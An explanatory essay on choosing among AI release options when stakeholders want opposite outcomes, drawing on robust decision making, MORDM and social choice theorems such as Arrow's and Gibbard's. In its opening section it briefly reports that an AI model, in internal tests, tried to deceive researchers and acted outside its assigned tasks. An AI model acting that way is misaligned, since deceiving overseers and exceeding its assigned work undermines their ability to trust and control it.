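# Choosing among AI futures when stakeholders want opposite outcomes

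## The problem: deciding under deep uncertainty when people want opposite things

On June 26, 2026, OpenAI launched its strongest model to date, GPT-5.6 Sol, but only for a small group of customers whom the US government had cleared. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), Washington had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model ahead of its launch. Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026) reports that Sol had improved most at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Officials asked for the limit because they wanted to keep such abilities from malicious users and hostile states. In OpenAI's own tests, Sol fell below the level that the company classes as critical. It found the beginnings of an exploit against the Firefox and Chrome browsers but produced no working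 one. OpenAI complied with the request but objected to such a process as a "long-term default", and a post on its forum, *Introducing GPT-5.6 series*, gave July 9 as the date for general release.

Three months later the company went further. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI dropped the model's October launch because, in internal tests, the model had tried to deceive researchers and had acted outside its assigned tasks. A developer with a new model can release it to everyone, stage the release, or hold the model back. Nobody can put agreed odds on the results of each choice, and the people affected do not all want the same thing.

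Decision making under deep uncertainty is a branch of policy analysis that grew out of similar problems in water supply, climate policy and transport, where the results of a decision depend on developments that nobody can forecast. Analysts typically run a computer model many times under different assumptions and look for options that perform acceptably across them. One method, many-objective robust decision making (MORDM), also handles conflicting goals. Whether MORDM and rival methods can guide decisions about AI depends a good deal on the kind of disagreement involved.

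### What makes uncertainty deep

The standard definition of deep uncertainty comes from Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study from the American research institute RAND. Uncertainty is deep when analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, the models of how the main driving forces interact, the probabilities of the key variables, or how to value the outcomes.

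In the case of Sol, a dispute about models might concern how much a tool that finds software flaws helps attackers when defenders have it too, and a dispute about probabilities might concern the chance that Sol's safeguards fail within a year. Even if the parties settled both, they could still disagree about whether a year of better software for everyone is worth one serious attack on a hospital network, or whether it is good for AI to spread quickly at all.

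Definitions of deep uncertainty often leave out this last part, disagreement about values. In a talk for scientists, Lempert (2021), in *Decision Support for Wicked Problems*, defined deep uncertainty as disagreement or ignorance about how likely different futures are and how actions lead to consequences, without mentioning values. Kwakkel, Walker and Haasnoot (2016), in *Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems*, included disagreement about "the outcomes of interest and their relative importance". If deep uncertainty is only about models and probabilities, more evidence could in principle reduce it. Evidence may also change what people want, but no measurement can settle whether an outcome is worth wanting.

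In their 2003 study, Lempert and colleagues named the diversity of beliefs and values as a key obstacle to consensus on long-term problems. They also observed that anyone who picks a strategy implicitly treats some futures and some values as unimportant. In their view, the best an analyst can do is make the decision maker aware of which ones.

### Three kinds of conflict

People can disagree about values in ways that call for quite different remedies, and the reactions to the Sol launch contain examples of each.

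In the mildest kind of conflict, people want the same things but weigh them differently. Dan Shipper, who runs the AI subscription service Every, told Axios in *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) that government involvement was important and that officials needed to find the right balance between safety and broad access. People who argue in these terms want both, but disagree about how much of one to give up for the other. This leaves room for compromise, since an option that greatly improves safety with only a small delay may satisfy nearly all of them.

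A conflict of direction, in which one party wants more of something and another wants less of it, is harder. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI and crypto czar, responded to the staged launch by warning that the United States was in a race and would depart from its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril". According to *消息称 OpenAI 取消发布 AI 模型 GPT‑6.1 Astra* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news item based on the Wall Street Journal's reporting, Dario Amodei, the head of the rival developer Anthropic, called on the whole industry in September 2026 to slow the development of frontier models so that safeguards could catch up, and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX agreed. Sacks was writing about access and Amodei about development, but their positions still illustrate a conflict of direction.

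Let a party's valuation of an outcome be *w* × *s* plus other terms, where *s* is the speed at which AI spreads and *w* is the weight the party puts on speed. The parties' values of *w* differ in size in a conflict of weights and in sign in a conflict of direction. When the signs differ, any change in *s* that pleases one party displeases the other, all else equal, so the parties rank the same outcomes in opposite orders, wholly or in part.

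Some conflicts over direction are less fundamental than they look. Sacks wants speed largely to keep a lead over China, and Amodei wants delay to allow time for safeguards. If they agreed on how speed affects both the lead and the safeguards, their positions might move closer together. Someone who opposes rapid social change in itself, or wants it for its own sake, would not have the same reason to change position.

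In the remaining kind of conflict, people disagree about what the problem is as well as how to solve it. Lempert and Turner (2020), in *Engaging Multiple Worldviews With Quantitative Decision Support*, observed this in many policy disputes. The officials who asked for the limited launch saw Sol as a security problem, while Sacks saw it as a matter of industrial competition. Roytburg and Nolan reported that other critics saw a government with unchecked power to decide which companies reach the market, with no published criteria or right of appeal. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* had raised a similar worry about private power, that a single company, Anthropic, now held a model, Mythos, that could break into a vast range of software. A better test of Sol's hacking ability would do little to answer people whose complaint is about who controls such models.

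Such disputes often reflect worldviews, connected sets of values, beliefs and policy preferences that groups share. Linnerooth-Bayer (2021), in *On Decision-Analytical Support for Wicked Policy Issues*, described worldviews as socially determined and often irreconcilable. They also make the kinds of conflict hard to tell apart in practice because, as Lempert noted, disagreements over values often turn into disagreements over facts.

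### How robust decision making sets up a problem

Robust decision making (RDM), the method that the 2003 study introduced and that MORDM extends, stress-tests proposed options over many futures to find where they fail. An analysis begins with four lists, which practitioners know by the letters XLRM:

- Uncertainties (X) are factors outside the decision makers' control that may affect how well an option turns out. For Sol, these would include the pace of progress at rival companies and the strength of the model's safeguards.
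- Policy levers (L) are the actions open to the decision makers, singly or in combination, such as the date of release and the list of approved customers.
- Relations (R) connect the levers and the uncertainties to results over time, usually in the form of a simulation model.
- Metrics (M) are the standards by which the parties judge results. Each metric becomes an objective once somebody says whether up or down counts as better.

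A future is one complete set of assumptions about the uncertainties (X) and relationships (R) together. Conflicts over how much an outcome matters, and over whether more of it is good or bad, both belong to the measures (M). A conflict over what the problem is can affect all four lists. For example, someone worried about unchecked state power would want the levers (L) to include published criteria and an appeal process, and might think an analysis without them had missed the subject.

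The method also reverses the usual order of work, which Lempert called "predict then act". In that order, analysts forecast future conditions, identify the best decision under those conditions, and then test how sensitive that answer is to the forecast. Each step requires agreement on the one before. Lempert argued that this breaks down under deep uncertainty: analysts underestimate how much they do not know, competing forecasts contribute to gridlock, and precise-looking predictions lead people to overlook possible surprises. In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025), he adds that advice based on predictions can undermine trust in the experts who give it.

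The reversed order is called "agree on decisions". The parties start with a proposed option, test it against many futures, find the conditions under which it fails, and revise it accordingly. RAND researchers did this for the regional transport plan of Sacramento, California. They ran a model of the plan over many futures and recorded whether the region met all its goals for mobility, equity and greenhouse gas emissions in 2035. They then used a statistical algorithm to search for the conditions that best separated success from failure, which included the fuel efficiency of cars. Planners could discuss that vulnerability without first agreeing on a forecast of fuel efficiency.

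In this approach, analysts consider probabilities only at the end, if at all. The 2003 study examined global sustainable development, and its leading candidate was a policy that set near-term limits on emissions per unit of output and relaxed them if they proved too costly. The analysts measured the policy's regret, the gap between what an option yields in a future and the best that any option yields there. The policy had high regret in 51 of 2,278 futures. They found that each of those 51 would have to be nearly ten times as likely as each of the others before a decision maker should switch to the alternative that performed best in them. The 51 would then have a combined probability of a little under one fifth. People with very different forecasts can agree on a decision if their estimates all fall on the same side of that threshold.

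This was a demonstration on a simple model, with RAND colleagues standing in for stakeholders, and Lempert and colleagues said it fell short of an exercise fit to guide policy. The conflict of values it tested was also fairly mild. The team judged outcomes by four measures of human progress, which differed only in how they weighted the terms of a single development index. The study defined a robust strategy as one with low regret in many futures and by many value measures. Such a strategy may not exist where one party's gain is another's loss.

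### A running example

The following case and its numbers are invented. A company has a powerful new model. It can release the model to everyone, stage it by giving it first to a limited group of approved users, or hold it so that nobody uses it. There are three futures: gradual progress in AI, fast progress with safeguards holding, and fast progress with safeguards failing.

Three parties have a stake in the decision. The growth party wants the benefits of AI to arrive soon, and the caution party wants above all to avoid a disaster. The dispersal party fears that AI will concentrate power. Each party scores every combination of option and future from 0 to 100 according to its own judgment.

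| Party | Option | Gradual progress | Fast, safeguards hold | Fast, safeguards fail | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | Release | 80 | 90 | 30 | 66.7 |
| | Stage | 60 | 70 | 50 | 60.0 |
| | Hold | 20 | 10 | 40 | 23.3 |
| Caution | Release | 60 | 50 | 0 | 36.7 |
| | Stage | 65 | 60 | 40 | 55.0 |
| | Hold | 50 | 50 | 60 | 53.3 |
| Dispersal | Release | 60 | 50 | 20 | 43.3 |
| | Stage | 30 | 20 | 30 | 26.7 |
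| | Hold | 60 | 60 | 50 | 56.7 |

By average score, the growth party ranks Release first, then Stage, then Hold. The caution party ranks Stage first, then Hold, then Release. The dispersal party ranks Hold first, then Release, and puts Stage last because staged access gives the model to only a chosen few, whereas Release gives it to everyone and Hold to no one.

The parties in the example differ in more than the weights they assign. If the company chooses Release and the safeguards hold, moving from gradual to fast progress raises the growth party's score from 80 to 90 and lowers the caution party's from 60 to 50, so the two disagree about whether faster progress is better or worse. The dispersal party cares about who gets the model, which is not included in the list of futures.

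A plain average treats the three futures as equally likely, and the parties may disagree about that. The caution party prefers Stage to Hold by less than two points. It would put Hold first if it raised its probability of failing safeguards from one third to above about 38 percent and split the rest evenly between the other two futures. The growth party would switch from Release to Stage once it thought failure more likely than not. The dispersal party would stay with Hold under any forecast, because it scores Hold at least as high as either alternative in every future.

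Even a perfect forecast would not end the dispute. If everyone knew that progress would be fast and the safeguards would work, the growth party would choose Release, the caution party Stage and the dispersal party Hold. If everyone knew that the safeguards would fail, all three would rank Release last, but the growth party would still want Stage while the other two wanted Hold. Better prediction can rule out an option, but the parties can still disagree about which of the remaining options to choose.

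Each option is some party's favorite on average, so the company cannot discard any of them as worse for everyone, and majority votes between pairs of options form a cycle. There are four main positions on what to do here. One is to show the trade-offs and leave the choice to people, as MORDM does, adding a computer search for options that no other option beats on every objective. Another is to set thresholds, where each party states what it would count as good enough and the analyst looks for the option that meets those demands in the largest share of futures. A third is deliberation, where the parties meet to debate the choice using the analysis, in the hope that some will revise what they want or how they see the problem. The fourth is to openly adopt an aggregation rule, a fixed procedure that turns everyone's rankings or scores into one collective choice, so that the parties who lose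 can see how the choice was made.

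## What social choice theory says about combining opposed rankings

Social choice theory studies how a group can turn its members' preferences into a collective decision. The subject goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda, who analysed voting methods in eighteenth-century France, and the economist Kenneth Arrow gave it its modern form around 1950. Its most famous results are impossibility theorems, which prove that no procedure can have all of a few properties that each seem reasonable. A company facing three parties who want three different things can use these theorems to see which properties each method of choosing must lack.

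### The majority cycle

Suppose the company in the running example puts each pair of options to a vote among the three parties.

| Vote | Growth | Caution | Dispersal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release or Stage | Release | Stage | Release | Release, 2 to 1 |
| Stage or Hold | Stage | Stage | Hold | Stage, 2 to 1 |
| Hold or Release | Release | Hold | Hold | Hold, 2 to 1 |

Release beats Stage, Stage beats Hold, and Hold beats Release. Whichever option the company picks, two of the three parties prefer the same alternative to it. Each party's ranking is consistent, and the cycle appears only when majority voting combines the rankings.

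Condorcet published this paradox in 1785. Arrow's 1950 paper *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* illustrates it with three voters choosing among disarmament, cold war and hot war. Arrow also thought it had happened in Congress, when the options were no federal aid to schools, aid to public schools only, and aid to both public and parochial schools.

Legislatures usually take proposals two at a time, and the winner of each vote faces the next proposal. If the company did the same, whoever set the order of the votes could choose the outcome, as long as everyone voted honestly. Release beats Stage, Stage beats Hold, and Hold beats Release, so the option left out of the first vote always wins. If the first vote is Release against Stage, for example, Release wins and then loses to Hold. Arrow later gave this as a reason for wanting collective preferences to be free of cycles, since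 the choice should not depend on the path taken to it.

### Arrow's theorem

Majority voting might just be a bad rule. Condorcet and Borda had examined particular rules and their defects. Arrow instead wrote down the properties that a good rule should have and asked which rules had all of them. His kind of rule takes each person's ranking of the options, ties allowed, and returns a collective ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives the conditions in the form that has since become standard:

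- **Unrestricted domain.** The rule gives a result for every combination of rankings that people might hold. With three parties and three options there are 2,197 combinations, counting ties.
- **Social ordering.** The result is always a full ranking from best to worst, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- **Weak Pareto.** If everyone strictly prefers one option to another, the collective ranking puts it higher too.
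- **Nondictatorship.** There is no one person whose strict preferences always prevail, whatever the others want.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The collective ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two. If nobody changes their mind about Release against Stage, a change of mind about Hold cannot alter which of the two ranks higher.

Arrow proved that when there are more than two options, no rule meets all five conditions. In place of weak Pareto, his 1950 version required that an option never fall in the collective ranking because someone comes to like it more, and that no collective preference be fixed regardless of what people want. Of the five conditions, pairwise majority voting violates only social ordering, and letting the caution party decide everything violates only nondictatorship.

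The usual proof works with decisive groups. A group is decisive if the collective ranking places one option above another whenever all the group's members do, whatever the other parties prefer. Weak Pareto implies that the group of all parties is decisive. The proof then shows that any decisive group with more than one member contains a smaller decisive group. Repeating this step leaves a single decisive party, who is a dictator.

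Part of the argument is that power over one pair of options extends to every pair. Suppose the growth party can secure Release over Stage even when both other parties oppose it. Suppose also that it ranks Release first, Stage second and Hold third, while the other two put Stage at the top. The collective ranking puts Release above Stage, by assumption, and Stage above Hold, because everyone agrees on that, so to be consistent it must also put Release above Hold. This follows however the other two parties rank Release against Hold, so by independence the growth party can secure Release over Hold whatever they think. Arrow's paper repeats this kind of step for two people until one of them controls every pair.

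It remains to show how a decisive group shrinks. Suppose the growth and caution parties are decisive together, and take the rankings of the running example. Both put Stage above Hold, so the collective ranking does as well. It must also place Release somewhere:

- If Release ranks above Hold, the growth party has prevailed on that pair against both of the others.
- If Release does not rank above Hold, it must rank below Stage, since Stage is above Hold. Only the caution party wants Stage above Release, so the caution party has prevailed against both of the others.

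In either case, one party's ranking of a pair has prevailed against everyone else's. By independence, it would prevail whenever the parties were divided in the same way over that pair, and it can then be shown to prevail on every other pair too. The same reasoning, applied first to the group of all the parties, shows that any larger decisive group contains a smaller one.

This last step relies on the same rankings that made majority voting cycle. Arrow concluded that no voting method, including plurality voting and proportional representation "no matter how complicated", can remove the paradox for every possible set of rankings.

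### Incentives to misreport

The company only has to pick one option, so it does not need a full ranking. Bonanno's *Misrepresentation of Preferences* notes that Arrow may have asked for too much by requiring one, and that one can look instead for rules that simply choose a winner. But these rules may give people a reason to lie about their preferences.

Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and Mark Satterthwaite, in a 1975 paper that Eichinger (2009) summarises in *Strategy-Proofness and Arrow's Conditions*, each proved a version of the theorem now named after them both. If a rule accepts any rankings, always picks exactly one winner without using chance, and allows at least three options to win, then either it has a dictator or some voter can sometimes get an outcome it prefers by reporting a false ranking. Specialists call this manipulation, and Conitzer and Walsh (2016),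 in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, stress that they mean it purely as a technical term.

The running example contains such a case. Suppose the company first holds a vote between Release and Stage, then puts the winner against Hold. If everyone votes honestly, the result is Hold, which the growth party likes least. But the growth party can vote for Stage in the first round instead of its favorite, Release. Stage then beats Release and Hold in turn, each by two to one. The growth party gets its second choice instead of its last, and the dispersal party cannot prevent this.

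When parties vote this way, the chair still gains power from setting the order of votes, but less obviously. A chair who wants Hold should now start with Stage against Hold instead of Release against Stage. The caution party would foresee that Stage would lose to Release in the final vote, so it would back Hold in the first vote.

Friedgut, Keller and colleagues proved that chances to gain by misreporting a ranking are not rare. When voters have random rankings of three options, and the voting rule is far from being a dictatorship and far from having only two possible winners, a random misreport by a random voter succeeds with non-negligible probability. A consultation about an AI model would probably instead involve a few organised parties who know one another's positions well, and they could choose their misreports with more care.

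Gibbard's theorem does not cover rules that use chance. If the company picked one party at random and did whatever that party wanted, no party would have a reason to lie about what it wanted. But this would leave the release of a powerful model to a lottery, which is hard to defend to the parties who lose.

### Sen's liberal paradox

Some choices seem to belong to particular people. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, the economist Amartya Sen (1970) showed that even minimal respect for such choices can conflict with unanimity. He proved that any rule will sometimes produce a cycle if it accepts every combination of rankings, follows unanimous preferences, and gives each of at least two people the final say over one pair of options. His proof does not use independence of irrelevant alternatives, so a rule that avoids Arrow's theorem by dropping independence can still be subject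 to Sen's.

In an invented case, two hospitals, North and South, share a single licence for an AI system that diagnoses patients. North can use it, South can use it, or neither can.

- North distrusts the system and would most like nobody to use it. If somebody must, North would rather do so itself, because it expects South to be careless.
- South is enthusiastic. It would most like North to use the system, because that would win over the doubters, and would next prefer to use it itself. It likes neither using it least.

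Each hospital has the right to decide whether its own doctors use the system. North would rather have neither hospital use the system than use it itself, so "neither" must rank above "North". South would rather use the system itself than have neither hospital use it, so "South" must rank above "neither". But both hospitals prefer "North" to "South", so unanimity requires "North" to rank above "South", which completes the cycle. If each hospital exercises its right, South ends up using the system, although both would have preferred that North use it.

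The main objection is to Sen's account of liberty. Sugden (2008), in *Liberty, Preference, and Choice*, called it misleading and listed several others who thought so, including the philosopher Robert Nozick. For Nozick, rights settle certain matters before any collective choice begins, and the group chooses among whatever is left, so rights do not themselves rank outcomes. On this view, the hospitals simply have a result that neither likes best and are free to make a deal, and so face no paradox. This seems a reasonable account of rights, but the conflict with unanimity remains, because people exercising their rights may still reach an outcome they all like less than another.

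A different account of freedom does not necessarily avoid Sen's paradox. In Philip Pettit's republican theory, people are free when nobody has arbitrary power over them, which is close to the dispersal party's concern. List argued in *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* that this kind of freedom is formally very similar to Sen's and faces a version of the same paradox.

In disputes about AI, people also disagree about who has a right to decide what. A developer may consider the release date its own business, while people who fear an attack on their hospital may consider it theirs. Arrow anticipated this difficulty when he remarked that nothing formal distinguishes a man's dislike of factory smoke on his own land from his distaste for other people's religion on another continent. Deciding which should count is itself a value judgment.

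### What the theorems cover

These results concern rules that must work for every set of rankings, or at least a wide range of them, so they do not imply that any particular disagreement is insoluble. Arrow wrote of the majority cycle that "the paradox need not occur", and for small groups it usually does not. Three parties can rank three options, without ties, in 216 ways, and only 12 of these produce a cycle. Real rankings are not random, so the proportion in practice may differ.

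If either the caution party or the growth party grew somewhat more worried about the safeguards, it would change its ranking, which would end the cycle in the running example and produce a clear majority winner. If the caution party moved Hold to first place, Hold would beat both other options by two to one. If the growth party instead moved Stage to first place, Stage would beat both of the others.

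Arrow required rules to handle every combination of rankings because he was thinking of a rule that people adopt before they know one another's preferences. A company or government that wants a standing procedure for all its future models is in this position. Arrow's theorem does not directly apply to a company that has one decision to make and already knows the parties' rankings. Related theorems cover a single known set of rankings, but they need the extra assumption that a rule must treat any two pairs of options alike whenever the pattern of preferences over them is the same, whatever else distinguishes the options. A company could reject this assumption on the ground that releasing a model is much harder to undo than holding it.

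Arrow's framework also applies to one person who judges options by several criteria, with the criteria taking the place of people. Suppose the rankings of the three options by speed, safety and wide access matched those of the three parties. Someone who always preferred the option that was better on most criteria would then have the same cyclic preferences. This matters for MORDM, where an analyst may have many objectives and only one client. The philosopher Susan Hurley objected to such uses of the theorem in ethics. She argued that a moral criterion, unlike a person who can change their mind, can rank given options in only one way, so it makes no sense to demand a rule that covers every possible combination of rankings. Her argument seems to apply to measured quantities, such as the number of attacks in a simulation. It is less convincing for whether more or less of a quantity counts as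 better, which can vary between parties and over time.

### Ways out and what they cost

Each known way around Arrow's theorem either drops one of his conditions or gives the rule more information than rankings contain. The four positions on opposed goals differ largely in which of these approaches they rely on.

**Restricting the rankings.** Arrow favored giving up unrestricted domain. In 1950 he saw no meaningful way to compare strengths of preference between people, and he was unwilling to abandon consistency. That left the hope that people's values would be similar enough to avoid the troublesome combinations of rankings. For example, majority voting works well when an odd number of voters have single-peaked preferences, meaning that the options lie along a shared line and each voter likes them less the further they are from a favorite point. Morreau, in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, points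 out that rankings like those in the running example do not fit any such line.

The drawback is that the rule does not work for people whose rankings fall outside the permitted pattern. The company cannot tell the dispersal party to stop caring who gets the model. Supporters of deliberation hope that discussion will lead the parties to voluntarily adopt rankings that a vote can combine. If it does not, the company still faces the original problem.

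**Comparing strengths of preference.** Another approach is to count how much each party cares. Adding up the average scores in the running example gives Release 146.7 points, Stage 141.7 and Hold 133.3, so Release wins. If the growth party had used a scale half as long, all its scores would be half as large. Its ranking and the relative size of its preferences would be unchanged, but Hold would win with 121.7 points, against 113.3 for Release and 111.7 for Stage. The result depends on whether a point from the growth party is worth as much as a point from the caution party, which cannot be determined from the scores. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sen proved more generally that numerical strengths of preference do not avoid an impossibility unless they are also comparable between people.

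Scores do not remove the incentive to misreport either. Gibbard derived his result from a more general theorem about games, which covers scores as well as rankings. If the others reported honestly, the caution party could get Stage chosen by adding six points to its score for that option.

Using grades requires somewhat less. If people grade options on a shared scale, a rule can rank the options by their median grade, and this satisfies versions of all five of Arrow's conditions rewritten for grades. If we treat the average scores as grades, Stage wins with a median of 55, ahead of Hold at 53.3 and Release at 43.3. Arrow acknowledged in a 2012 interview that his theorem did not cover this kind of voting. But the parties have to mean the same thing by the same grade. If their grading standards may be very different, a result similar to his impossibility theorem applies.

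Under the position that sets thresholds, each party grades an option as either good enough or not good enough. This avoids the need to measure how much each party cares, but counting the parties whose demands an option meets treats one party's "good enough" as equivalent to another's. A party with stricter standards will find fewer options acceptable, and may suspect that others have set their standards high on purpose.

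**Giving up independence.** Borda's method gives each option points for its place in each ranking. With three options, first place earns three points, second place two and third place one. In the running example, all three options tie at six. The method uses more information from the rankings than pairwise voting does, and some scholars don't consider this a flaw. The political scientist Gerry Mackie argued that in the 2000 US presidential election, voters' opinions of Ralph Nader were relevant to whether the public preferred Al Gore to George W. Bush, because Nader was also on the ballot.

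The drawback is that the result can depend on options that nobody wants, which whoever draws up the list of options can exploit. Suppose somebody adds a fourth option, Stage with a year's delay, and first place now earns four points. If every party ranks the delayed version last, the other three tie at nine. If the growth and caution parties rank it directly below Stage instead, Stage wins with nine points, while Release gets eight and Hold seven. No party has changed its view of Release, Stage or Hold, and all of them rank the delayed version below Stage.

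Voters can also exploit the method by putting a strong rival to their favorite at the bottom of their list. When critics raised this, Borda is said to have replied that his scheme was intended for honest people. Nicholas of Cusa, who recommended the same method in the fifteenth century for electing Holy Roman Emperors, wanted voters to first swear an oath and rid themselves of all sin.

Supporters of an explicit aggregation rule have to either give up independence or compare strengths of preference, and accept the drawbacks of whichever they choose. When they choose the rule also matters, because a company that looked at the scores first would in effect be picking the winner. With the current scores, adding them up selects Release and taking the median selects Stage.

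**Accepting an incomplete ranking.** The company could also rank one option above another only where all the parties agree, and leave every other pair unranked. An analyst who shows people the Pareto set and lets them choose from it does something similar. This never overrides anyone, but it eliminates no options in the running example because the parties are split on every pair. The company could keep a little more of Arrow's consistency requirement by asking only that strict preferences be consistent, but this does not solve the problem, because Gibbard showed that some group of people must then hold vetoes.

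Arrow made a similar criticism of the welfare economics of his time, which looked for situations in which nobody could gain without somebody else losing. He thought this was useful for narrowing the choices, but could not guide policy without a further principle for choosing among those that remained. He also saw no reason to consider only changes that harm no one, unless one regards the status quo as morally privileged. An AI company that waits for unanimity will stay with the status quo. If it has not yet released its model, it will continue to withhold it, and the growth party will lose without a vote being held.

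## The case for showing trade-offs instead of weighting them

In the running example, Release wins if the analyst adds up the parties' average scores, but its total of 146.7 points doesn't show that it is the caution party's worst option. Supporters of many-objective methods see this as the main fault of weighting. Choosing weights before anyone has seen the options determines whose goals will be sacrificed, and the resulting single score doesn't show whose they were.

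*Many-objective robust decision making for managing an ecosystem* (Singh, Reed and Keller, 2015) argues that environmental planners should first show people the range of available trade-offs, so that they choose a policy "with the knowledge of what is possible". Analysts in this field commonly write down one utility function, a formula that converts every result into a single measure of value, and look for the policy with the highest expected utility. If the formula leaves out a goal, such as the survival of a species, people who hold that goal cannot see what they would lose under the policy. Giving each goal a weight does not solve the problem, because one set of weights leads to one policy and so fixes the compromise in advance.

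Early weighting also assumes that people already know what they want. *What Lies beyond the Pareto Front?* (Osika, Zatarain Salazar and colleagues, 2023) cites research suggesting that people often work out their preferences only when they face a choice. If so, weights collected beforehand are partly guesses.

Weighted sums can also miss good compromises. Suppose three options score (100, 0), (0, 100) and (45, 45) on two objectives. No other option matches the balanced one on both objectives, so it belongs to the Pareto set. But whatever weights the analyst picks, the balanced option has a weighted average of 45 and one of the extremes has at least 50, so the balanced option never ranks first.

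### How MORDM works

Plain RDM starts from a list of proposed options. People with conflicting goals may struggle to draw up a good list, as Bartholomew and Kwakkel (2020) point out in *On considering robustness in the search phase of Robust Decision Making*. Kasprzyk, Nataraj and colleagues (2013), in *Many objective robust decision making for complex environmental systems undergoing change*, a group that included Lempert, therefore had a computer search for the options. Their method, MORDM, has five steps if one counts the final choice:

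1. **Formulate the problem.** Analysts and parties draw up the four XLRM lists and turn the metrics into objectives. Nobody assigns weights.
2. **Search for options.** An evolutionary algorithm generates options at random and runs each through the model in a single reference future, usually made up of best estimates. It discards any option that another matches on every objective and beats on at least one. It then combines and slightly alters the rest to make new options, and repeats the process. After many thousands of trials, the survivors approximate the Pareto set.
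3. **Re-test the survivors.** The analysts run every surviving option through thousands of other futures. They usually draw these by Latin hypercube sampling, which divides the range of each uncertain factor into equal slices and samples from every slice. They then score each option's robustness, for example as the share of futures in which it meets certain thresholds.
4. **Find the conditions of failure.** In scenario discovery, an algorithm looks for a "box", meaning a range of values for a few uncertain factors, that contains many of the failures and few of the successes.
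5. **Choose or go back.** The parties explore the results on interactive charts. If they dislike everything they see, they can change the objectives, the levers or the thresholds and start again.

Analysts judge a box by its coverage, the share of all failures that fall inside it, and its density, the share of futures inside it that are failures. Suppose an option fails in 200 of 1,000 futures, and a box contains 150 futures, 120 of them failures. Its coverage is 60 percent and its density is 80 percent. Enlarging the box would usually add both failures and successes. Analysts also want a box that restricts only one or two factors, because people have to remember it and watch for it.

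Kasprzyk and colleagues tried the method on the water supply of a city in the Lower Rio Grande Valley in Texas, which can buy water on a regional market. *Many-objective de Novo water supply portfolio planning under deep uncertainty* (Kasprzyk, Reed and colleagues, 2012) had already compared ways of buying water for the same city on six objectives, both over ten years and in a single year of extreme drought. The 2013 study added the re-test over many futures. According to Singh and colleagues, accounting for robustness dramatically changed which version of the planning problem the team preferred and which trade-offs were available. This supports the view that an analyst should not settle the definition of the problem too early. But the objectives all belonged to one city, so the case did not involve parties who wanted opposite things.

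### The lake study

Singh and colleagues came closer to a conflict between parties. They used a standard test problem in which a town decides how much phosphorus to release into a lake over 100 years. The amount in the lake changes from year to year as follows:

*X*(*t*+1) = *X*(*t*) + *a*(*t*) + *Y*(*t*) + *X*(*t*)^*q* / (1 + *X*(*t*)^*q*) − *b* *X*(*t*)

Here *X* is the phosphorus in the lake, *a* is what the town releases and *Y* is what flows in naturally. The lake removes a fraction *b* each year, while its sediment releases some phosphorus back into the water at a rate that depends on *q*. Above a certain phosphorus level, this recycling adds phosphorus faster than the lake removes it, and the lake tips into a polluted (eutrophic) state and does not recover by itself.

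The town benefits economically from polluting. Singh and colleagues gave it five objectives, each standing for an imaginary group of residents: high total utility, high utility for people living now, high utility for future generations, low average phosphorus, and a high chance of staying below the tipping point. Their search found 399 strategies, and they picked three to represent different preferences. The table shows how each performs as a percentage of the available range, where 100 is best.

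| Strategy | Low phosphorus | Total utility | Present utility | Future utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | 11.9 | 92.6 | 86.1 | 93.6 |
| Compromise | 59.0 | 62.1 | 72.1 | 78.1 |
| Low phosphorus | 100.0 | 5.1 | 22.1 | 4.5 |

For comparison, the team also found the strategy that maximised expected utility alone. They then re-tested all the strategies in 90,000 futures, 10,000 for each of nine assumptions about the natural inflow. Under the compromise strategy, the lake tipped in only 2 of these futures. The utility strategy and the one that maximised expected utility each led to tipping in 30,000. Because a ruined lake also harms the economy, the two strategies that put utility first failed on utility as well.

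The 30,000 failures are exactly the futures generated under the three assumptions with the highest average inflow. The failure rate of one third therefore depends on how many such assumptions the team included and doesn't measure how likely the lake is to tip. The comparison between strategies is more informative, since the compromise succeeded in nearly all of the conditions in which the other two failed. However, the team varied only the natural inflow and kept the lake's properties fixed.

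To pick the compromise, Singh and colleagues chose the strategy whose worst score across the objectives was highest. They called this rule ad hoc and acknowledged that it assumes everyone is willing to make equal sacrifices. The study was meant to show the benefits of not combining objectives in advance, but it still relied on a rule for combining them at the end. Real parties might have bargained for a nearby strategy instead, but the strategies around the compromise were much less robust.

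The conflict was also milder than it looks. If low phosphorus and high utility were exact opposites, any strategy's two percentages would add up to 100. The compromise's add up to 121, so each side could get more than half of what it wanted. Both sides also wanted to keep the lake from collapsing.

### The price of robustness

In MORDM, the choice of reference future can hide a sacrifice just as weights can, because the method searches in that one future and considers the others only afterwards. An option that is slightly worse in the reference future but much better in others may therefore never be re-tested. In the running example, all three parties score Stage above Release if the safeguards fail. A company that used this as its reference future would drop Release during the search, and the growth party would never see its favorite on the chart.

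Researchers have tried two remedies. *Incorporating deeply uncertain factors* (Watson and Kasprzyk, 2017) introduced the first, multi-scenario MORDM, in which analysts repeat the search in several futures that earlier options handled badly. Eker and Kwakkel (2018) selected these futures more systematically in *Including robustness considerations in the search phase of Many-Objective Robust Decision Making*. They kept only the futures in which every outcome fell in the worse half of its range, then chose the most varied set of these. The second remedy, robust optimisation, tests each candidate in a sample of futures during the search and looks for the best robustness scores directly.

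Bartholomew and Kwakkel compared all three methods on a version of the lake problem with four objectives and five uncertain factors, and re-tested every option in 10,000 futures. The table shows their results for plans that fix the town's releases in advance. They pooled the options from all three methods and counted how many from each remained in the Pareto set for robustness. They also measured hypervolume, which is roughly the share of possible outcomes that a set of options matches or beats.

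| | MORDM | Multi-scenario MORDM | Robust optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options found | 90 | 291 | 7 |
| Still in the Pareto set for robustness after pooling | 1 | 25 | 7 |
| Hypervolume in the reference future | 0.283 | 0.268 | 0.053 |
| Model evaluations | 500,000 | 2,500,000 | 15,000,000 |

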